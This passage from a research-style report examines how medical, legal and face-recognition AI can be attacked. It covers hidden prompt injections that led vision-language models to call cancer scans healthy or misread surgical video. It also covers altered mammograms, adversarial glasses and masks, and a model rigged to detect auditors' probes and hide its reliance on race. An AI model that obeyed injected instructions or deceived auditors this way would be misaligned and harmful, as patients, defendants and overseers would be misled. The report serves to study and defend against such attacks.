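Some other ordinary changes to images cause serious errors. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* describes a model for detecting tumours in microscope images. It remained accurate under heavy JPEG compression, but slight blur, which pathologists still found tolerable, made it miss 2,476 of 50,000 small image sections that contained tumour. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a classifier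 of bowel tissue was right for 91% of clean images, 66% of images with poor focus and 40% of images with motion blur.

Although blur isn't designed to fool a model, it systematically removes fine detail from the whole image, and many of these models rely on that detail. This may also explain a result in Gabriel and Yusuf's audit. When they smoothed the attacked X-rays to try to remove the attacker's pattern, accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, about what guessing among three diagnoses would achieve. They do not report accuracy on smoothed images that had not been attacked, so the smoothing itself could have caused much of the drop.

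In the same audit, Gabriel and Yusuf also tested ordinary variation in language. They wrote 20 short case descriptions in standard English and in Nigerian Pidgin, and asked two language models for a diagnosis. Llama 3.1 got 16 right in English and 13 in Pidgin. N-ATLAS, a model made for Nigerian languages, got 17 right in English and 11 in Pidgin. Twenty cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but a clinic that tested its model only against deliberate attacks would miss worse results for patients who describe their symptoms in Pidgin.

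### Tumours added and erased

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained one image generator to add cancerous-looking tissue to normal mammograms and another to remove cancers from mammograms that showed them. They then gave the altered images to a diagnostic model.

| Original image | Images | Model right on the original | Answer reversed after alteration |
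|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 74 | 44 | 42 of 44 |
| No cancer | 364 | 319 | 209 of 319 |
| Total | 438 | 363 | 251 of 363 |

The overall reversal rate was 69%, but it does not measure the same weakness as the experiments with faint changes. If the generator really erased the tumour, "no cancer" is the correct description of the altered image, and a perfect model would have given that answer for all 44. The model sorted the altered images by their intended appearance better than it sorted genuine ones, with an area under the curve of 0.94 compared with 0.82. The tumours that the generator drew may have been more obvious than real ones.

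The model was also weak, missing 30 of the 74 cancers without any attack. A better model might have rejected more of the artificial tumours.

Zhou and colleagues showed five breast radiologists a set of mammograms, half genuine and half altered, and asked whether each image was real. The radiologists each spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After studying 100 altered images next to the originals, they took a similar test. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%.

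The radiologist who spotted 71% of the fakes also rejected 6% of the genuine images. In a clinic where one mammogram in 1,000 was fake, that radiologist would reject about 60 genuine images for every 1,000 read and still miss the fake nearly a third of the time. A colleague who spotted only 35% of the fakes but rejected almost no genuine images might be more useful in practice. Clinic radiologists could also compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, which might expose a tumour that had vanished. But they don't expect half of their images to be fake, so they might be less alert to fakes.

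Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues asked radiologists for diagnoses in their 2019 study. They added tumours to some lung scans and removed them from others. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in nearly all the scans with added tumours and missed it in nearly all those with tumours removed. When the researchers told them about the tampering, the radiologists did better but still made many mistakes. Having a doctor check the software's answer therefore offers little protection against this kind of attack, because both rely on the same altered image. If the scanner digitally signed each image, the hospital could detect any later changes.

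### Instructions hidden in images and video

Prompt injection requires neither gradients nor an image generator. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. Each model had to describe the image. The attacks added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in another image just before it.

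GPT-4o missed the cancer in 22% of unaltered cases and 89% of attacked ones. The figure rose from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tiny or faint lettering, which a person might not notice, worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models.

These results come from 18 images, with each question asked three times, and none of the patients was healthy. Even without an attack, the models did poorly at diagnosing cancers that a doctor could easily see. But the difference between the attacked and unattacked cases is much too large to be due to sampling chance.

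Clusmann and colleagues also tried prompting the models to behave ethically. This cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not clearly help the other three models. Using a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer did not solve the problem either. The second copy also received the image with the hidden instruction, so its errors were unlikely to be independent of the first copy's.

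In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models 100 short video clips of operations and set them tasks such as detecting bleeding or finding a sponge that surgeons might leave behind. The researchers put misleading statements either in the text accompanying the clip or on the screen.

| Model | No attack | False statement in the text | False statement on screen throughout |
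|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

A statement shown only briefly reduced accuracy less. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than 70% of the answers right when the statement appeared only near the beginning or the end, and its answers sometimes included a warning that the on-screen text did not match the video.

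The attacks could make a model miss bleeding or report it where there was none. In a smaller test with ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that didn't, a false statement that there was no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the clips with bleeding from 100% to 77%. A false report of bleeding lowered its accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 90% to 67%, and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. Surgical video normally has text on the screen, so Zhang and colleagues also disguised the false statement as information from the equipment. The disguised version misled three of the four models less often than the obvious one, but it misled o4-mini-high just as often.

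Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed results. With the false "no bleeding" statement on screen, Qwen's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, but o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The models' written reasoning already contained mistakes about how the blood was flowing and how much there was, so the statement seems to have affected how they described the video as well as their final answer. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only ten clips.

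All eight models in the two experiments date from 2024 or 2025 and are several generations behind those available in December 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and later models may have improved further. The results can't establish that, because a model can get much better at reading scans without getting better at ignoring instructions in them. A hospital would need to repeat the tests on the version it intends to use.

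### Glasses, make-up and masks

Face-search software converts each picture into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares the templates. To avoid recognition, an attacker has to alter a new picture so that its template moves away from the one in the database. Passing as someone else is harder because the template has to move towards one particular template.

In the classic experiment, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used the gradients of face recognition models to design coloured patterns, which they printed and attached to glasses frames. Three people wore the glasses in front of a camera, and the models failed to recognise them in nearly all the pictures. Posing as a chosen person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only about 16%.

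This was a white-box attack, and the researchers photographed everyone indoors under steady lighting. The models had to choose among only 10 or 143 people. An attacker trying to incriminate a chosen victim in a search of 19 million custody images would have to make the victim's picture score higher than those of many natural lookalikes.

Later experiments used more realistic conditions. In 2021 Nitzan Guetta and colleagues designed make-up for 20 volunteers without using the parameters of the system they were trying to evade. As the volunteers walked along a corridor past cameras, the system identified them in 47.6% of video frames without make-up, 33.7% with make-up applied at random, and 1.2% with the designed make-up. Random noise on X-rays likewise did some harm, but far less than designed noise. Alon Zolfi and colleagues printed a pattern on fabric face masks. A system recognised about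 3% of people wearing these masks, compared with at least 83% of people wearing other masks.

These physical tests were small, with 3 to about 30 participants each, and used research models rather than the products that British police have bought. They are evidence that evasion is possible, but they did not measure how often it would work against Cognitec's or Idemia's software in the street. A physical attack also has to keep working as the wearer turns or walks into shade. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical images are easier targets in this respect because hospitals take them from standard positions with standard exposure.

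The human check in a police search helps against attacks that implicate an innocent person, but not against attacks that hide the culprit. If a forger makes faint changes to a clip so that the search returns an innocent man, the operator who compares the two faces still sees two different people, unless the forger picks a victim who resembles the person in the clip. But if a burglar's glasses keep the burglar's own photograph off the list of matches, the operator never compares it with the footage.

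Police who keep the original footage can repeat a search later with better software, which gives them an advantage over the attacker. In 2021 Valeriia Cherepanova and colleagues published LowKey, a program that alters people's photographs before they post them online so that face recognition systems cannot match them. It cut the accuracy of services from Amazon and Microsoft to below 1%. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then argued that such protection cannot last, because anyone who has collected the pictures can wait for a new model that the changes do not mislead. A patient wrongly told they are healthy, however, may not be able to wait for a better diagnostic model.

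### Attacks on predictions about court cases

Rohit Raj and V. Susheela Devi also attacked models that predict court decisions. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023), they altered written descriptions of the facts in court cases and found that existing models were not robust to the changes. Because these models predict what a court decided, the experiment does not measure how often an attacker could cause a wrong verdict about who committed a crime. Unlike a small change to pixels, a small change to words can also alter the facts, so the prediction ought to change if "he had a knife" becomes "he had no knife".

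A language model that summarised evidence for a court would face the same risk from hidden instructions as one that reads scans, since either side could hide instructions in a document it submits. The medical experiments make such an attack plausible, but they can't be used to estimate its success rate, because legal documents are longer and opposing lawyers also read them.

A model's owner can also be the attacker. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute to build a model whose predictions depended on race. They examined it with two popular tools that explain a model's decisions by feeding it many slightly altered records. The model detected these artificial records and used a harmless factor for its predictions on them, so the tools could report that factor and miss race. An auditor who relied on the explanations might have approved the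 model. A check of its error rates for each group of real defendants would have been harder to evade.

Simple risk scores such as the PSA offer much less scope for a gradient attack. The PSA has nine factors, so by the square-root rule for images, a carefully chosen change is only about three times as effective as a random one of the same size. The scoring rules are public, so anyone can see which answers lower the score without probing the tool. But the factors are facts such as age and past convictions, which court staff take from records, so a defendant would have to falsify those records to get a better score.

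## Evidence on whether anyone attacks these systems in practice

People have cheated software that pays medical bills or checks identities. But as of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone harming a patient by tampering with the images or records that a diagnostic model reads. An attack counts as confirmed here if a victim, court or regulator has established that it happened. Many published "AI incidents" are researchers' demonstrations that an attack would work, or warnings that one may come.

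### Reasons to attack medical software

Along with their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues argued that people have financial motives to attack diagnostic systems. American insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, so anyone who can change a diagnosis can change a payment. One estimate put American medical fraud in 2011 at up to $272 billion. Drug companies have a motive too, because a successful cancer drug can bring in more than a billion dollars within a few years, and regulators increasingly accept measurements from scans as evidence that a drug works. Standardized scans also make attacks easier to prepare.

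One of their scenarios was based on a Florida dermatologist who was sent to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Suppose an insurer paid for removing a mole only if a model classified the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might send in pictures of other patients' melanomas, but the insurer could catch this by comparing each picture with earlier ones of the same patient, since skin is almost as distinctive as a fingerprint. A faint adversarial change to the patient's own picture could make the model classify it as melanoma and leave those distinctive features intact. If the dermatologist did this only with borderline moles, a human auditor could hardly prove that the model's answer was wrong.

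Insurers could cheat in the other direction, by altering eye scans so that fewer patients qualified for surgery.

All these scenarios were hypothetical. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that nobody had yet found such advanced attacks in health care, but that cruder gaming was very common. Some providers "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they performed. Other gaming involves no false statement. On its website, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tended to reject that combination. It advised them to bill instead for the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure.

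In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019), Finlayson was more cautious about imaging than about billing. He said attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic yet, because he could find no insurer that used image models to approve claims. He also thought attacks meant to hurt patients were unlikely, since few people seemed to want to hack pacemakers even though researchers had known how for more than a decade.

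Since then, software has gained more influence over payment. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. An 83-year-old man in Seattle with a painful back condition learned that AI had made the decision after he was refused cover for an injection a third time. His doctors had sent in more documents each time. Doctors in that position have a reason to learn which wording the software accepts, though this is not evidence that any have manipulated it.

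The clearest confirmed case of someone corrupting clinical software for money involved its vendor. In 2020 Practice Fusion, an American company that made software for patient records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle federal investigations. It had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for designing alerts that would prompt doctors to prescribe more opioids. The case was about kickbacks, so it did not establish whether the alerts harmed particular patients. The company wrote the alert rules itself and had no need to alter the software's inputs, so a test of how well the software resisted altered inputs would have found nothing wrong.

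### Attacks and workarounds

The writer Tom Slee objects that many supposed attacks may be attempts to correct the software's mistakes. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019), he defines a workaround as a change to the input that makes a wrong answer right, the opposite of an adversarial example. If nobody knows the right answer for the case, an observer can't tell the two apart.

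Slee's best example comes from Ontario, where the legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied welfare caseworkers. A rule-based scoring system had taken over decisions about what clients were entitled to, leaving caseworkers to enter the data. They learned to enter it in ways that produced the decisions they thought the client's needs and the law required. An auditor might call this manipulation, but some clients would have gone without help if the caseworkers had stopped.

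Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image when they take it, so investigators could detect later changes. Slee replied that this would block workarounds as well as attacks and would treat doctors as suspects, but would do little about insurers who refuse valid claims in the hope that nobody appeals.

The objection is strong for billing and benefits, where people often disagree about whether the rule is fair, but much weaker for diagnostic images. A doctor who thinks a model has misread a scan has no need to alter the pixels, because doctors can usually overrule the model openly, and a fingerprint would not prevent that.

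### Easier ways to cheat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defences had studied "toy games" in which the attacker is given an image and may change it only very slightly. Real attackers can often choose their own input and have no reason to keep the change small. People who stream boxing matches illegally get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the poorer picture. Someone who wants a camera to mistake them for another person can wear a realistic mask. The mask can look nothing like the wearer, because a guard who sees it has never seen the face underneath.

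Faint changes to an image are useful to an attacker mainly when a person who knows what the image should look like will also see it, as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside the software. If no human looks at the image, a cruder change would work.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

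In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

The phishing sample would have missed highly successful attacks, which make the detector confident that a page is harmless, because the researchers examined pages that it classified with low confidence. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than their paper's title.

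They also argued that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Gradient attacks used to require expertise, but this is changing. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including a gradient attack. Two of the three agents completed all 18 of their runs, for less than a dollar per run. The experiment shows that the necessary skill can now be bought cheaply, but an outsider would not normally have the model or the data and may still find them difficult to get.

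### Surveys and incident records

In *SoK*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 106 American health workers, about one in eight of them doctors, how feasible they thought various attacks were. The survey did not count actual attacks. On a scale where higher numbers mean more feasible, respondents gave an average rating of 2.4 to patients altering the data that a model reads, 4.6 to health workers doing so and 5.2 to cybercriminals. Their most common worry was inaccuracy caused by poor data.

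*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports another survey, of 271 people who work with AI in various industries. The conditions for six well-known types of attack do occur in practice, though researchers often assume that attackers know more than they usually would. The people responsible for these systems may not be able to recognize an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports interviews at 28 organizations, where most machine learning engineers and security staff lacked the skills to protect their models.

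Incident databases look more alarming than they should because their definition of "incident" is loose. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) analyses 6,639 labelled incidents. Of these, 6,297 come from lists of software vulnerabilities, which record weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. The other 342 are reports of harms and controversies, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

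The AI Incident Database also includes experiments. One report in it, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), describes a prompt injection study led by researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul. They made commercial language models give unsafe medical advice in more than 94% of the interactions they tested, but no patient received the advice.

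*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which AI agents took harmful actions or served an attacker's purposes. The agents worked in many fields, mostly outside medicine. Researchers staged 89 of the incidents to demonstrate an attack on a product, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Another 72 caused real harm, but only two of them involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. Typically, an agent deleted the wrong files while doing its assigned task.

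This is good evidence that accidents cause most of the harm people notice. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers, unlike researchers, usually do not publicize their successes. A hospital may also not notice that a model has misread a scan, which is harder to detect than a company's missing database.

Researchers have also found weaknesses in products that clinics already use. The security company HiddenLayer reports that in the fall of 2025, one of its researchers noticed during a routine medical visit that the doctor was using a popular AI assistant to write up notes. Within two hours, according to the company, its researchers had worked out a complete attack using hidden instructions. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks and benefits from the publicity, but it tested a real product rather than a research model. Chang and colleagues cite news reports that simple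 tricks could make a medical AI give harmful prescribing recommendations. These findings show that the products were vulnerable, but they don't show that anyone had used the weaknesses against a patient. Hospitals and vendors seldom publish the security tests they commission, so the published ones may not be typical.

### Ransomware and a doubtful report

Criminals attack hospitals, usually by locking their computer systems and demanding a ransom. According to Healthcare in Europe, someone in Ireland's health service opened a malicious email in March 2021. Malware from the email spread unnoticed for weeks, then shut down systems across the country, and recovery took months. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one of the hospitals said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Cyberattacks have harmed patients by making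 results unavailable rather than wrong.

Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable. An intruder who can encrypt scans may also be able to alter them, but altering scans is a poor way to extort money unless the intruder tells the hospital about it.

One website, AI Security Wire, claims that someone attacked a diagnostic model. Its *Incident Report* states that a hospital trust in the east of England confirmed the attack in May 2026. Over six weeks, someone had reportedly made faint changes to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays so that an AI system would miss disease. The report names neither the trust nor the vendor, and its details are hard to reconcile. The changes were supposedly designed to make the model give confident healthy results, yet the vendor is said to have noticed them because the model's scores had drifted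 towards the middle of the range. Without a statement from the trust or a regulator, this does not count as a confirmed attack. Even in this account, radiologists had read all the X-rays, and nobody had established that a patient came to harm.

### What the lack of confirmed cases is worth

Tampering with a diagnosis could easily go unnoticed, since even accidental misses are hard to discover and trace to the software. If an attacker changed only the copy of a scan sent to the model, the original in the patient's record would show no sign of tampering.

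If only one successful attack in 100 were ever recognized and made public, there would be a 5% chance that the public had heard of none after about 300 attacks. If one in ten were, the chance would reach 5% after about 28 attacks. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that there haven't been thousands of attacks, but weak evidence that there haven't been a few dozen.

The better reason to think such attacks are rare is that few people would gain from them. Anyone who wants money from an insurer can submit a false bill, and a criminal who wants money from a hospital can use ransomware. Chang and colleagues mention a recent American crackdown on health care fraud in which prosecutors charged 193 people over losses of $1.6 billion. More people would gain from attacking an image model if insurers began to pay only for what the model confirmed.

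### Who gains from a false match or a false score

In criminal justice, suspects have the most to gain from attacks, and they have long used simple methods. The man who stole the watches in Detroit wore a baseball cap. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks and shone lasers at cameras, and the government responded by banning masks at protests.

There are confirmed cases of people deceiving identity-checking software. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He got past face checks run by the company ID.me with forged driving licences that showed him in various wigs. Other people have obtained genuine passports with a morphed photograph, which blends two faces so that both people can use the document. Slovenian police have reported around 40 such cases. These checks compare one face with one document, so the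 cases are not evidence of how often suspects evade a police search of millions of pictures.

Someone who wants to frame another person can also fabricate evidence. In 2024, police in Maryland arrested a school's athletic director over a fake, AI-generated recording in which the principal seemed to make racist remarks. The recording deceived people rather than forensic software. A forger can also mislead a face search unintentionally, as the bank thief in Fargo may have done by using a stolen picture of Angela Lipps.

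Some of the best-documented manipulation of inputs is by the police. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), Clare Garvie of Georgetown University described how New York detectives searched with a blurred picture of a man stealing beer and got no useful matches. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead, and arrested one of the men the software returned. Detectives also edited pictures before searching, for instance by pasting open eyes over closed ones. They were probably trying to find the culprit rather than frame anyone, but the software was comparing features that were not the suspect's.

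Officials can also change how a tool works. Reuters reported in 2018 that the American immigration agency ICE had altered the software that assessed whether to detain people while their cases were pending, so that it could no longer recommend release. In New Jersey, prosecutors accused a police sergeant of skipping a step when he calibrated machines that test drivers' breath for alcohol, and of certifying that he had completed it. In 2018 the state's supreme court ruled the results from those machines inadmissible, which affected more than 20,000 people. British police chiefs' decision to go back to a lower match threshold also made wrong matches more likely, though it was not sabotage.

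The sociologist Angèle Christin, who did fieldwork in American courts, described in 2017 how some probation officers changed the information they entered into risk-scoring software until it produced the score they thought appropriate. Like the caseworkers in Ontario, the officers may often have been right. But a defendant whose score rose as a result could not challenge the change without a record of what the officer had first entered.

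## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

Testers can measure how often a model fails by running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. This works well for common mistakes. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases wrong, its true error rate is very probably between 3.7% and 6.5%. Rare failures are harder to measure because a test of ordinary size may not include any. Failures that someone causes on purpose may not show up in a test of any size.

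### Tests that find no failures

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and each test case is an independent draw from the cases the model will meet in use. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that found no failures:

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients can rule out a death rate above 5%, but can't rule out a rate of 4%.

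To show that a model fails on fewer than 1 case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Only cases where the failure could occur count. To show that a skin classifier misses fewer than 1 melanoma in 100, a tester needs 300 melanomas, and the classifier must catch them all. If 2% of referred patients have melanoma, finding that many requires 15,000 patients. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 melanoma in 10,000 would require 1.5 million patients.

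In 1993, Butler and Finelli described this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a permitted failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

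Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test. An observer with no prior opinion who sees software run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours. Anyone much more confident than that must have had other reasons. A developer's good record is one possible reason, but it adds less than people might expect. If n earlier products all met the standard, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical tests.

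Diagnostic software is easier to test than flight software. Nobody expects it to fail as rarely as once in a billion cases, and a computer can run it on stored images much faster than patients arrive. Butler and Finelli calculated that, to meet that one-in-a-billion target, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, needs about 16 months.

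In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test itself had become more important. One such doubt is whether the tester's answer key is right. If 1 in 500 of the reference diagnoses in a medical test is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 60 times in 30,000 cases. In the audits of DERM, the reference diagnosis for many lesions was only a dermatologist's opinion, so those data could not have confirmed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

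A test without failures also applies only to the version and conditions tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. The performance of Epic's sepsis model, for example, varied widely across nine hospitals. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only running the repaired program for a long time can give confidence that it hasn't. A hospital that installs a retrained model therefore can't simply count the old version's failure-free cases as evidence for the new one.

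### Why an attacker breaks the inference

The 3/n bound assumes that test cases are drawn the same way as the cases the system will face in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for a case the system gets wrong.

The model in the earlier example adds up 50,176 weighted pixels. Random noise that shifts each pixel by 0.01 would reverse its answer for that patient only if the noise moved the total about 180 times as far as it usually does. A tester could add fresh noise to the image a billion times without seeing a failure, and would correctly conclude that random noise of that size is harmless. But an attacker who shifts each pixel by the same 0.01 in the right direction reverses the answer on the first attempt.

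The tester and the attacker are concerned with different quantities. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write both of them out as possible goals for training a model f:

Average risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Adversarial risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over all patients the model will be used on. L is the loss, which can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε, the limit in the threat model. With this loss, the average risk is the average error rate, and the adversarial risk is 1 minus the robust accuracy.

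Adversarial risk can't be lower than average risk, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged, but it can be much higher. The chest X-ray classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked in 2018 had an average risk of 5.1%. Its adversarial risk was 100% when an attacker with full access to the model could make faint changes to the images.

Suppose a hospital uses that classifier for 100,000 patients, and someone attacks the images of 100 of them. If every attack succeeds, all 100 get a wrong diagnosis, but the number of patients diagnosed correctly only falls from about 94,900 to about 94,805, and the classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 94.8%. Even if the hospital knew the classifier's usual accuracy exactly, it would have to check the diagnoses of more than 300,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small.

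The average is still informative for the hospital as a whole. If attacks are that rare, the 5,100 accidental errors do far more harm in total than the 95 or so extra errors from attacks. But while the accidental error rate is a roughly fixed property of the software, the share of cases attacked depends on who gains from an error and how easily they can cause one. That share could rise quickly if someone published a method that worked.

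### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which trains a model to have a low adversarial risk. Developers attack the model's training images, usually with several gradient steps, and then adjust the parameters so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. They repeat both steps until the model stops improving. Because each image needs a new attack every time, training takes far more computing, about ten times as much in one recent medical study.

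*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) covers five sets of small medical images. Without adversarial training, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 1.6% reduced the models' accuracy to about zero. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to between 57% and 74%, but made the models 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.6% to 76.1% for microscope images of bowel tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% for retinal scans.

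Mouton and colleagues traced this loss of accuracy to patterns that are too faint for people to recognise but still help predict the diagnosis. They isolated these patterns with a method devised by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. They chose a wrong label at random for each training image, altered the image slightly so that an existing model would output that label, and recorded the wrong label as correct. To a specialist, the results would look like ordinary images with nonsensical labels. Yet a new model trained only on these images classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns, because nothing else in the images matched the labels. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on these patterns, since an attacker can easily reverse them, but the model then loses the accurate predictions that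 depended on them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that the protection varies greatly between tasks. The table gives accuracies from their paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*.

| Task | Ordinary model, unaltered images | Ordinary model, attacked images | Adversarially trained model, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5% | 0% | 80.2% |
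| Diabetic eye disease | 89.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Fourteen chest conditions | 86.5% | 45.0% | 81.6% |

Xu and colleagues' variants of the method raised the figure for eye disease to 34%, which is still far too low for clinical use. Their attack took only four gradient steps, and one with more steps would probably have done more damage to all three models. Mouton and colleagues used a stronger combination of attacks, so their lower figures for protected models may be more realistic.

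Adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found no loss for chest X-rays or mammograms, though they did find one for lung ultrasound. For mammograms, however, the training also brought little benefit. The ordinary model already resisted attacks fairly well, and for most attack strengths the trained model was no more than five points more accurate under attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and cites a proof by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that for some kinds of data, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack conflict whatever the training method.

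Robust accuracy also depends on how large a change the developers prepared for. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a model trained against attacks of several sizes at once. On small photographs of everyday objects, it was right 94% of the time with no attack. Its accuracy fell to 83% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.8%, 69% at 1.6%, and 48% at 3.1%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of these four figures.

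In Mouton and colleagues' tests on images of bowel tissue, the ordinary model correctly classified 88.6% of unattacked images and almost none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained model correctly classified 76.1% of unattacked images and 57.5% of attacked ones. At those rates, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 18% of images are attacked. No hospital is likely to face attacks on that scale. A hospital worried about a handful of attacks would do better to keep the ordinary model and protect the images on their way from the scanner.

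Adversarial training can also help models handle accidental changes to images, which could strengthen the case for using it. When Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults, the adversarially trained models did better on four of the five image sets. On damaged tissue images, accuracy was 46%, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. On these figures, the adversarially trained model would make fewer errors overall if more than about 37% of images were damaged that badly. Training directly on damaged images might achieve as much with fewer drawbacks, but the researchers did not test this. Resistance to attacks does not always bring resistance to accidental changes. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' adversarially trained X-ray models remained sensitive to increased contrast, and handled it well only when the training also included images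 with altered contrast.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A hospital could keep its accurate model and add a detector that flags suspicious images for a doctor to read. Researchers have proposed many detectors, but most have failed when someone attacked both the detector and the model.

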